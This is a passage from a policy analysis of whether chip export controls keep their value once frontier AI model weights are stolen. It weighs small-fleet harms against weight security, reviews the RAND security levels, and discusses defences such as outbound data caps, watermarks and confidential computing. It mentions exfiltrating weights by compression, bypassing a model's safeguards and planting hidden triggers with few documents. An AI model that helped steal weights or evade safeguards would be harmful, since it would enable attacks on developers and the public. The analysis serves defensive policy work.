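| Separately planned attacks on many networks | Grows with the number of targets | Time before defenders fix flaws, people to use the access | Moderate: calculation from tests on single networks |
| Help for novices with biological weapons | One copy or less | Laboratory skill, materials, equipment | Moderate: one trial, with mid-2025 models |
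| Expert weapons design | A few copies | Simulations, materials, physical tests | Weak: calculation only |
| Targeted intelligence | One to a few dozen copies | Access to material, analysts | Weak: calculation only |
| Distillation of one skill | One to a few dozen copies | Quality of the student | Weak: calculation and an indirect comparison |
| Distillation of general ability | Hundreds of copies or more if speed matters | Failed training runs, loss of the lead | Weak: calculation only |
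| Mass persuasion by conversation | Hundreds of copies for a large electorate, far fewer for a known group of voters | Accounts, attention, free alternatives | Weak: calculation only |
| Bulk surveillance | Grows with the number of people watched | Collection, quality of the first filter | Moderate: calculation from camera numbers, little on actual practice |
| Automated AI research | Grows with the chips available for experiments | Data, time for experiments | Moderate: developers' spending on experiments and training |

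## Do the analysts admit the small-fleet exceptions?

Some harmful uses of a stolen model seem to need only one copy or a few dozen, so anyone who relies on the deployment-scale argument should say that it doesn't cover those uses. Few analysts say so directly. Ord does, by making an exception for thieves who want high performance on a small number of tasks. Others only imply a limit with a phrase like "at scale", or discuss chips without mentioning theft. An analyst could instead argue that even the smallest harmful uses need more chips than a thief could get, but nobody discussed here does.

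An analyst's silence on a topic is weak evidence of what they think about it. Someone writing a short commentary on DeepSeek may have left out stolen weights because they seemed irrelevant, because the point seemed obvious, or for lack of space.

### What "at scale" leaves out

ChinaTalk's November 2026 article on the rule about rented chips comes closest to stating the deployment-scale argument in full. It estimates how far the rule delays China in computing power, then warns that the gap in model capability is probably narrower, partly because of "the potential for stolen weights". It immediately answers that "deploying distilled or stolen models at scale requires compute", and adds that the rule's threshold is low enough to catch "large inference deployments".

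The words "at scale" and "large" both imply that the sentence covers only large deployments, which leaves open whether a small one could do harm. Without "at scale", the sentence would still be true, since any use of a model takes some chips, but it would be no reason to value the controls, because the thief might already have enough.

The same writers wonder whether Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips will try harder to steal weights. They conclude that "the need for good opsec at American labs has only increased" (opsec is operational security, the practices that keep secrets from leaking). They evidently don't think chip controls make theft harmless. But they may be worried about large-scale use or the loss of research secrets, so this isn't an admission about small fleets either.

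IFP used similar wording in spring 2025, when it urged the government to stop Nvidia from selling 1.3 million H20s to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It said the chips would help Chinese companies develop frontier models and "deploy them at scale", an argument that does not involve theft.

IFP also supports its case with dangers that may require only a few copies of a model. It notes that the best models could complete 5 percent of the attacks in a cybersecurity benchmark in late 2023 and a third of them in late 2024, and that over the same period models began to outperform expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Withholding 1.3 million chips can delay a Chinese company that has to train a model with such abilities, which is the case IFP has in mind. It would do much less against a company that had stolen one, so after a theft the argument is weakest for these dangers.

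### Analysts who do not mention theft

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that chips matter more as models do more of their reasoning at the time of use. They write that a company with more computing power can achieve "large-scale deployment" sooner. They discuss smuggling, stockpiling and gaps in the rules, but not stolen weights, and they give no example of a harmful use that needs few chips.

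Lin and Heim acknowledge that the controls are incomplete, calling them "cumulative constraints" rather than "absolute barriers". They also describe how quickly the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with a small fleet benefits from such a fall as much as a large company does, but Lin and Heim conclude only that large companies' advantage in computing power becomes more valuable.

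Heim's other work doesn't settle the matter. His 2023 paper with Pilz and Brown concerns people who train their own models, not thieves, and his remark to ChinaTalk about fewer users and fewer AI agents is again a claim about quantity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* contrasts an ecosystem with a single training run. A reader could naturally extend that contrast to a single stolen copy, but the piece itself does not.

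*Ban the H20*, Somala's guest post for ChinaTalk, doesn't mention theft either, but it discusses a similar case, in which an American developer publishes the weights of a model better than anything China has. Somala calls this "a form of technology transfer". In his view, the competition then shifts from inventing models to spreading them through the economy, where China may be better placed. This contradicts the deployment-scale argument, which predicts that a rival with the weights would lose at that stage because it lacks chips.

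His reason is that Chinese developers run models more efficiently. He calculates that if the controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, a thirtyfold efficiency advantage would still let it run about twice as much inference. The thirtyfold figure comes roughly from comparing the costs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. Lin and Heim doubted that such comparisons showed a real advantage, because DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin and Google had not yet published prices for its own reasoning models. Some of DeepSeek's savings also come from the design of its models, so a thief running a stolen American model with a different design would get only part of the benefit.

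Somala disagrees about premise 2, the number of copies that China can run. He argues that many scattered clusters add up to a large capacity. When he says that inference can work well on "smaller, distributed clusters", he is comparing them with clusters of 10,000 chips, so he is not conceding a small-fleet exception.

### Amodei's essay

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) makes the best-known case for the controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the essay in January 2025, when many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. He expected that AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, then at least for a while "only the US and its allies have these models".

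Amodei doesn't mention theft in the essay, but it would make that sentence false, because China would have the model without having trained it. Replacing "have these models" with "can run these models in large numbers" would repair the argument. The change would also suit his picture of advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, since a country needs a large population. But the repaired version is the deployment-scale argument, which Amodei doesn't make.

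Amodei is unusually frank that small fleets escape the controls. He believes the controls were never designed to keep China from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". He mentions reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which cost around $1 billion. If they all had the H100's memory, they could run about 2,080 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, far more than an intrusion into one network or a search for a few software flaws could use. Amodei doesn't consider how dangerous a fleet of this size would be in the hands of a thief, because he is discussing what it takes to train the next model.

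Amodei's silence in the essay does not amount to a denial. Schneider (2025) published an interview with him on 5 February, shortly after the essay, and its listed topics include technical defences against AI espionage and DeepSeek's willingness to produce information about biological weapons. Amodei was evidently prepared to discuss both, but in the essay he did not connect them with his case for chip controls.

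### Works that state the limit

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) make the clearest admission in *Self-Destructing Models*. They write that chip controls may hinder the training of large models but "do not necessarily restrict inference-time computing and small-scale adaptation" once someone has the weights. They had in mind the leak of Llama, which Meta had shared only with approved users before someone put it online for anyone to download. They add that American controls can't stop malicious people in countries that the controls don't cover.

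Their evidence was that hobbyists could run versions of Llama with billions of weights on a laptop by storing each weight in fewer bits. They inferred that the controls might also fail to prevent "large-scale deployment", but the laptop example only shows that one copy needs little hardware, and a million copies would still need a million times as much. They also wrote that even the largest models could run on ordinary hardware, which is no longer true if a copy of Kimi K3 takes 24 H100s. Their point about small-scale use is stronger, because a determined thief can probably get the three servers that such a copy would need.

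Henderson and colleagues proposed making model weights less useful to a thief. In a small experiment, they trained a language model that could classify people's professions but would be hard for an adversary to adapt to identify their gender. If the method worked for dangerous abilities in frontier models, a theft would matter less whatever chips the thief had, but one low-stakes task on a small model is little evidence that it would.

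Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list "low-compute specialized models with dangerous capabilities" among the limitations of governing AI through chips. A specialised model trained on good data can become very good at one task with far less computing power than a general model needs. They therefore explicitly admit that some dangerous uses of AI need few chips. But they are discussing models trained with little computing power, not copies of a stolen model. When they discuss leaks, they worry about information that governments require from developers and data centres.

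They also write that how much falling costs undermine chip-based controls largely depends on the importance of "relative versus absolute capabilities", a distinction that applies directly to theft. A company competing for customers depends on relative capability, while someone looking for one exploitable flaw needs only a fixed level of ability. They recommend using the computing power that governments can control to protect society against risks from "ungovernable compute", and so concede that some dangerous computing will remain out of reach.

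In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat chips and weights as separate problems. They expect a country's economic power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and on "the number of AI chips on which they could run", which is close to premise 3. They also think protecting weights from a rival superpower is implausible, because it could take years of extreme effort and drive away the many foreign researchers at American companies. They would rather superpowers compete in chip production and drone manufacturing than try to be the only ones with capable AI.

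Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about terrorists. They write that if the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction became public, its abilities would be "accessible to anyone, including terrorists". That could only be true if a terrorist group could also get the chips to run the model. They therefore admit the exception by saying who could do harm, but they don't say how many copies of the model it would take.

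Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that chip controls "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors", which is harder to reconcile with this. They support the claim with a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation is a reason to think that terrorists can't train a frontier model, but it is little evidence about what they could do with a finished one they had obtained. On its own, the claim would amount to denying the small-fleet exceptions, but they also recommend protecting weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders, arguing that no single measure is enough.

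| Work | Does it discuss theft or leaks of weights? | What it says about small fleets |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk on rented chips | Yes | Limit implied by "at scale" and "large" |
| IFP on the H20 | No | Limit implied by "at scale", but not for a thief |
| RAND on DeepSeek | No | Silent |
| Somala | No, only published weights | Silent |
| Amodei | No | Admits that they escape the controls, silent on the harm |
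| Henderson and colleagues | Yes, leaks | Explicit admission |
| Sastry and colleagues | Leaks of information held by regulators | Explicit admission, for cheaply trained models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Explicit about terrorists, without a number of chips |

### What official thresholds can show

BIS's November rule requires no licence when Chinese customers share fewer than about 758 H100s at a foreign data centre. This might suggest that BIS thinks a fleet of that size is harmless.

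This is doubtful because BIS's other rules require a licence to send even one H100 directly to China. But that requirement isn't decisive either, since BIS could consider one chip harmless and still want to control every shipment because small shipments add up over the years.

A better explanation may be that BIS can't police smaller fleets. Sastry and colleagues note that large data centres are easier to detect, more expensive to build and less common than small ones. They add that governments can't yet reliably monitor what people do with chips, so export controls have to depend on who the user is. Amodei similarly says that $1 billion of economic activity can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide. A limit of 24 chips would presumably also bring BIS many more licence applications.

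BIS may also have wanted to spare ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues discuss the worry that even a high threshold for identity checks could eventually cover a sizable part of the AI industry. A regulator who shared this worry might leave small fleets alone even while believing some were dangerous.

An older rule on supercomputers uses a threshold that has little to do with running a stolen model. It restricts exports for machines in China that reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed. When Chinese companies could still buy H20s freely, a company that stayed just below the limit could have run about 112 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. The limit on physical size makes sense for machines whose chips work closely together, as in training or weapons simulation, but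 it is almost irrelevant to a thief because copies of a model run just as well in separate buildings.

Thresholds therefore show where officials are prepared to intervene, not where they think harm begins. This could change if small fleets became easy to police. IFP and Hendrycks et al. favour chips that can verify their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach known points. If BIS had such a system and still ignored small fleets, that would be better evidence that it considered them harmless.

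### The June 2026 order

The government acted very differently when it restricted access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

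Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how the department relaxed the order. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on the more specialised of the two models. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The order made no exception for light use, so a Canadian needed a licence to ask Fable 5 even one question. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The best evidence that a few copies of a model are enough is also for this kind of work.

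Woodward and Rogoyski discuss the order alongside an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. If each target took 100 million tokens, AISI's budget for one attempt on its simulated network, the campaign would have taken 3 billion. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 could process that in about six and a half days. Officials who wanted to prevent another such campaign would have had good reason to ignore the volume of use.

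The order is limited evidence, however, because it concerned a model running on Anthropic's chips. The foreign users it targeted didn't need chips of their own, so the government didn't have to decide how many chips would make a thief dangerous.

The order's legal form may also explain why it set no limit on volume. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at CFR, says the government can require a licence before a foreigner in the United States receives an export-controlled item. Such a rule applies to a person and an item, and for an item like a technical design, one disclosure is enough to trigger it. The former control on model weights didn't limit the number of copies either. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, not on how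 much the model was used.

The government's motives are uncertain too, and it published no criteria. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Jordan Schneider, the podcast's interviewer, said the administration and the company were on bad terms. McGuire saw a real change in the administration's view of AI risk, but called its policy reactive and fairly chaotic. He thought it "insane" that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make them reach China.

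How the dispute ended may be more informative than the order. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks because Anthropic had tightened the safeguards, not because they had agreed to use the model less. This suggests that officials were worried about what the model would help people do. Tighter safeguards would not help after a theft, because the thief could remove them. To be consistent, officials would therefore have to worry about a stolen Fable 5 even if it ran on only three servers, though McGuire's complaint is that they were not consistent.

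### Does an admission weaken the argument?

How much the exceptions matter depends on what the argument is supposed to prove. They don't affect the claim that chip controls keep some value after a theft. They do matter to the claim that the controls keep most of their value, because one has to compare the harm the exceptions allow with the harm the controls prevent. A single sufficiently harmful exception would refute a claim that theft no longer matters much.

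None of these analysts makes the last claim, and ChinaTalk says nearly the opposite. Admitting the exceptions would mostly clarify what their argument covers, but it would still be worth doing. ChinaTalk's sentence about stolen models comes right after it mentions stolen weights and begins with "However", so a hurried reader could take it as an answer to the whole problem of theft. It would have been clearer to say that a thief needs many chips to use a stolen model throughout an economy, but perhaps only a few to attack a hospital's network.

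Defenders of the argument have to specify in advance what they mean by a large effect. Otherwise, they could say that large effects need many copies, then refuse to call any effect large if a few copies can produce it. A sceptic could then fairly object that the argument can never be wrong, because it treats every counterexample as an exception.

They could mean the amount of harm, in which case premise 3 would be false if a few copies could help someone start a deadly epidemic. Or they could mean particular kinds of activity, such as economic output and AI research. Premise 3 would then be much easier to defend, but premise 4 would have to address the epidemic.

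## Do the exceptions shift the main burden to weight security?

If 24 chips are enough for a thief to do serious harm, a government can't count on chip controls to prevent that harm. It follows fairly directly that weight security is the main defence against small-fleet uses of stolen weights, such as breaking into one network. The broader claim that weight security is the main defence overall, counting every loss a theft could cause, also depends on how large the small-fleet losses are compared with the losses from uses that need scale.

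The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* comes close to the overall claim. It credits chip controls with helping the United States keep its lead in AI, but argues that this advantage "hinges on" protecting American breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. If so, the controls would be worth little after a theft, which the deployment-scale argument denies. A RAND study of how to protect weights calls them a "critical leverage point" because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing. That is a good reason to guard the weights, but it doesn't show that guarding them matters more than limiting chips.

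For small-fleet uses, weight security matters more than chip controls, but it may not be the most important defence, because governments can protect more than chips and weights. Hendrycks and colleagues mention companies that make DNA to order and screen their customers to keep dangerous material from them. Software companies can fix flaws, though Lohn (2026) warns in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, that writing a fix is easier than getting it installed on machines that can't be shut down. These defences also work against someone who uses a free model, which weight security does nothing about. However, weight security doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand what a thief will do.

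### A model of expected loss

To compare the two defences overall, one needs some way of adding up the losses. The following model does not come from any of these authors, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that a thief gets the weights, S the loss that would follow from small-fleet uses, and M the loss from uses that need scale. Then

expected loss = p × (S + M)

Chip controls lower M. Weight security lowers p, and so reduces both kinds of loss. Suppose that p is 0.3, that chip controls cut M to a quarter, and that better security halves p. If S is 20 and M is 80, chip controls alone give 0.3 × (20 + 20) = 12, while security alone gives 0.15 × (20 + 80) = 15. If S is 60 and M is 40, the order reverses:

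| Defence | S = 20, M = 80 | S = 60, M = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Chip controls alone | 12 | 21 |
| Weight security alone | 15 | 15 |
| Both | 6 | 10.5 |

With these assumptions, the two defences are equally good when small-fleet uses make up a third of the total loss. More generally, let c be the fraction of M that remains under the controls and q the fraction of p that remains with better security. The controls do better when

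S / (S + M) < (q − c) / (1 − c)

A government can rank the defences without knowing p, the chance of theft, but it still needs to know how much each defence would achieve. Earlier estimates were that the controls would deprive a Chinese thief of 94 percent or 38 percent of the value of uses that scale in proportion to computing power. If the losses to others fall by the same proportions, then under the higher estimate, halving p does as much good as the controls when small-fleet uses make up 47 percent of the loss. Under the lower estimate, halving p is better whatever their share. But if security could reduce p by only a quarter while controls still cut M to a quarter, small-fleet uses would have to make up more than two thirds of the loss for security to do better.

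The ranking can also change once a government has chip controls. In the first case, the controls reduce the expected loss to 12. Tightening them enough to halve M again would reduce it to 9, while halving p would reduce it to 6. Weight security can therefore be the better next step even if the controls have reduced the loss more so far, unless it costs much more.

The model counts only losses from theft, so it leaves out the benefit of chip controls in slowing a rival's own training. The value of p doesn't affect the ranking, but it affects how much either defence is worth paying for. A research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists the likelihood of theft among its open questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, so there is too little evidence to estimate that likelihood.

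### The share that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the share of S either, and rare disasters make it especially hard to estimate. Suppose that M is 80 and that an epidemic would count as 20,000 on the same scale. If a theft raised the probability of such an epidemic by one in a thousand, S would rise by 20. At three in a thousand, S would rise by 60, and security alone would then do better than controls alone, by 21 to 24. No experiment could distinguish between these probabilities. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of their success.

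S should also include only the harm a stolen model enables beyond what people can already do with open-weight models. BIS used this reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model from its short-lived control on weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's view that anyone seeking to threaten national security would have "no incentive to divert" such weights. As open-weight models improve, S shrinks for every closed model that doesn't stay ahead of them.

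The gap could widen again, however. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Until now, hackers have made good use of free Chinese models. CrowdStrike, a security company, says they used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the best free models stop improving at cyberattacks, stolen models will add more to what attackers can already do, and small-fleet uses will make up more of the loss from theft.

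### Does a shortage of chips encourage theft?

The model treats p as independent of chips, but a thief deciding whether to steal an AI model will consider how many chips are available to run it. Ord's reasoning implies that a shortage makes theft less attractive, since the thief still has to pay for inference. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee makes a similar argument about selling access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Even if the stolen model were unreleased and better than anything on sale, OpenAI could release it too and win the customers back.

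A chip shortage also makes it slower to train a model instead of stealing one. If training a model as good as the target takes 5.4 million H100-days, a developer with 300,000 H100s needs 18 days, while one with 30,000 needs 180. Theft saves the developer with fewer chips ten times as much time, even before counting experiments. This would be a reason to answer yes to ChinaTalk's question about whether the November 2026 rule will lead to more theft.

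Whether a chip shortage makes theft more or less attractive depends on what the thief wants. At 24 chips per copy, 300,000 H100s can run 12,500 copies and 30,000 can run 1,250. A thief who wants to serve an economy gets much less from the smaller fleet, and that loss may outweigh the training time saved by stealing. But a thief who wants only 20 copies can run them on either fleet, so the theft still saves half a year of training and the shortage takes nothing away. A shortage may therefore discourage theft for large-scale uses but leave thieves who need only a small fleet at least as motivated as before.

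If the shortage raises p overall, it offsets some of the benefit of the controls. To cancel that benefit completely, p would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.75 when S is 20, but only to 0.43 when S is 60. A fall in p could matter as much. If a shortage lowered p from 0.3 to 0.2 when S is 60, the controls alone would bring the expected loss to 14, slightly less than with security alone.

Chip controls may also mean that developers need stronger security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage suggests making the costs of stealing AI systems "much greater than the costs of recreating them". By that standard, a model that is harder to recreate needs stronger security. Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A state that can't get enough chips might spend a similar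 amount on stealing a model, even if training one would nominally be cheaper.

### Evidence for either effect

Some evidence suggests that scarcity encourages Chinese developers to take capabilities from American models, but it concerns distillation rather than weight theft. CNAS (2026) notes that a developer who distils a model through its ordinary service uses American data centres to generate the training data, which saves the developer's own limited computing power for other work. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA have accused China-based AI companies of the practice. But distillation is also useful to a developer with plenty of chips, and it may reduce the demand for stolen weights, because someone who can learn most of what a model does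 by asking it questions has less reason to break into a data centre.

Lohn gives other reasons for a growing interest in theft, none of which depends on a shortage of chips. He thinks China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, when the leading models began to offer an advantage in cyber operations. Because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Anthropic and similar companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which makes them attractive targets even to an intruder with no interest in weights.

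He also describes reasons for China to hold back. In his view, Chinese developers compete mostly to spread cheap models that are good enough, rather than to have the most capable one. The Chinese government also worries that foreign models might contain hidden triggers, which researchers have shown can be planted with only 250 documents. That worry would presumably deter it more from putting a stolen model into every bank and factory than from running one on an isolated server for a single operation.

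Records of attempted thefts, particularly those Khanna requested from the developers, could help separate these explanations. If scarcity encourages theft, attempts should increase most among companies that relied on chips rented abroad, after they lose access to them. If the models' cyber abilities are the main attraction, attempts should have increased when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, including among groups whose access to chips hasn't changed. And if scarcity mainly discourages theft, developers who lost their chips should become less interested in weights, though perhaps more interested in methods that reduce the compute needed for training.

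The comparison will be difficult. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so any response may take months to appear. Developers are also getting better at detecting intruders, which would increase the number of known attempts even if the real number stayed the same. Easing the controls would offer another test, but the January 2026 rule doesn't provide a clear one. Lohn testified in April that, according to the commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of the chips the rule made available, apparently because Beijing preferred to support domestic suppliers.

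Chinese espionage was extensive long before the chip controls. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* lists alleged targets from F-35 fighter designs to modified corn seed, and cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that around 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state. A service of that size may already be trying to steal frontier weights. If so, its chance of success depends mostly on how well the weights are defended, and changing the chip supply would hardly alter p.

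### Thieves who pass the weights on

So far S has covered only what the original thief does. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also redistribute an unrestricted version of the model at scale. Let r be the chance that a thief passes the weights on, and R the loss from what the recipients do with them. The expected loss becomes

p × (S + M + r × R)

If most recipients want only a few copies and can rent chips in countries the controls don't cover, the controls do little about R. When S is 20 and M is 80, adding a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 200 erases the controls' advantage, leaving both defences at 18.

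Publication would be the worst form of transfer, because nobody could undo it. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They reason that terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

However, a state would have good reasons to keep stolen weights to itself. Banerjee argues that publishing them would harm the state diplomatically, since the developer could prove the theft. For example, the developer could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the published version. China's proposed export ban also suggests that its government wants to hold on to powerful cyber tools. It would have little reason to give criminals a model that they could use against Chinese networks.

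Selling the weights privately to another government would be less conspicuous. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay over $100 million, but doubts that weights are worth that much when free models are only a few months behind and the buyer also lacks chips. A state could also lose the weights to an insider or another intruder, so r would not be zero even if the state never meant to share them.

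Thieves without a state's interests have fewer reasons for restraint. Banerjee considers activists who publish a model because they believe everyone should have it. *The Inevitable Emergence of Black Market LLM Infrastructure*, a forum post about open-weight models, predicts a trade in models like the existing trade in malware and stolen data. It argues that the most dangerous user may be someone with skill and intent but much less computing power than a state. The post gives no evidence that such a market exists, but chip controls are least likely to stop the kind of buyer it describes.

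### A state and a criminal group

The two meanings of "main burden" are equivalent for a criminal group. It has no economy to run and no army to supply, so M is close to zero unless it sells the weights to a state. If it operates outside the embargoed countries, the chip controls barely affect it. For the Chinese state, M may be most of the loss. A state is also more likely to succeed in stealing the weights, and security good enough to stop a criminal group may not stop a state.

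Suppose that the state has a 0.25 chance of stealing the weights, with S at 20 and M at 80. The group has a chance of only 0.05, but S is 100, because it is less afraid of retaliation and more likely to pass the weights on. Treating the two losses as separate and adding them gives:

| Defence | Loss from the state | Loss from the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Chip controls | 10 | 5 | 15 |
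| Security that stops only the group | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Chip controls and security that stops only the group | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Security that stops the group and halves the state's chance | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Combining chip controls with the weaker security is similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and in this example it does better than the stronger security alone. But a loss of 10 remains, and half of it comes from the state's small-fleet uses, which neither measure reduces. Only security that can stop a state from stealing the weights would reduce that half.

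## How much of that burden can weight security carry?

Outsiders can't tell whether any developer could stop a state from stealing its weights, but there is a common scale for describing how close one has come. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, differ in the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

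| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
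| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If SL3 works as intended, it stops most of the thieves whom chip controls hardly affect. A criminal group that buys 24 H100s to run one copy of a stolen model spends about $1.2 million, roughly the budget of the largest attack SL3 should withstand. Whether security stops a state depends on how much the state wants the model. SL4 might defeat the routine work of a large intelligence service, but a government willing to spend what Stuxnet reportedly cost would fall in the scale's top category of attacker.

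Nevo and colleagues did not think any developer could reach SL5 with 2024 methods. They expected it to take years of research and help from national security agencies.

### What developers claim

Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It listed more than 100 measures, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The standard explicitly did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that single out the company.

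Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for a model that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for the whole industry, not claims about what Google had achieved.

That order looks odd because some kinds of misuse may need few chips. Automated AI research needs a great many, so export controls already hinder a thief who wants to do it. Cyberattacks and biological weapons may need only one copy of the model, so prevention depends more on weight security, yet SL2 should stop only a lone professional. DeepMind may have reasoned that a model that barely reaches the lower thresholds adds little to what free models offer, or that heavy security would slow useful work. A model able to automate AI research would presumably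 also be very good at cyberattacks, so the higher level would apply to the worst cases anyway.

More recent evidence comes from *AI Security Priorities*, which Nevo helped to lead. It draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and describes AI developers as facing state threats that no company can handle alone. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Better information sharing came second, and the highest-ranked way of physically protecting weights came fourth, so they evidently did not expect developers to solve the problem through better security.

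Employees of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, helped write the agenda, and they disclose that its recommendations could expand their market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that this interest had influenced the agenda. A security company gains when the threat looks frightening, but Anthropic had no such motive for saying that its standard left out targeted attacks by states. The companies' answers to Khanna's letters, if they become public, would show how much has changed since.

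### Keeping the file in the building

A developer can't lock the weights away, because the chips read them constantly. But the weights file is enormous compared with the answers customers receive, so a developer can limit the data leaving the computers that hold the weights to roughly what customers need. Anthropic's 2025 standard included an early version of this limit.

A rough calculation shows why a cap on outbound data is attractive. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, 128 H100s produce at most about 2.5 billion tokens a day, or about 10 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 fill 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so with a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about nine months to copy them out, even using the entire allowance. Using all of it would also leave customers with no answers, and they would notice on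 the first day. The cap has to be looser for a model that produces images or video, since its ordinary traffic is larger.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe similar hardware, but its purpose is to let governments check that a data centre isn't secretly training a large model. They suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry answers but not the data that chips exchange in training. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The slow link would also make it harder to take the weights out.

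Nine months is the maximum, however. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) concludes that thieves could get weights out of a compromised data centre much faster than defenders have assumed. A developer therefore needs a wide margin and a good chance of noticing the intruder before the theft is complete.

Brown and colleagues find forensic watermarks the most promising of the defences they studied. These hidden marks in the weights let a developer prove where a copy came from. They are cheap, but they only help after a theft. They might discourage a state that fears the diplomatic consequences of publishing a stolen model, but they would hardly worry a group that runs the model on three private servers and never shows it to anyone.

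### Hardware that guards the weights

Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, keeps unauthorised software from reading the data a chip is processing, even software run by the data centre's owner. It also encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chips. *AI Security Priorities* ranks it fourth by importance.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why confidential computing is not enough. The chip controls access to its memory but doesn't encrypt the weights there, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Confidential computing also adds about 10 to 20 percent to response times, and most inference still runs without it. The paper's own software scatters the weights around a chip's memory, so that someone who captures the raw contents gets disordered fragments. This is presented as a way to make theft harder, not to guarantee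 secrecy, and it doesn't help if an intruder controls the developer's own server.

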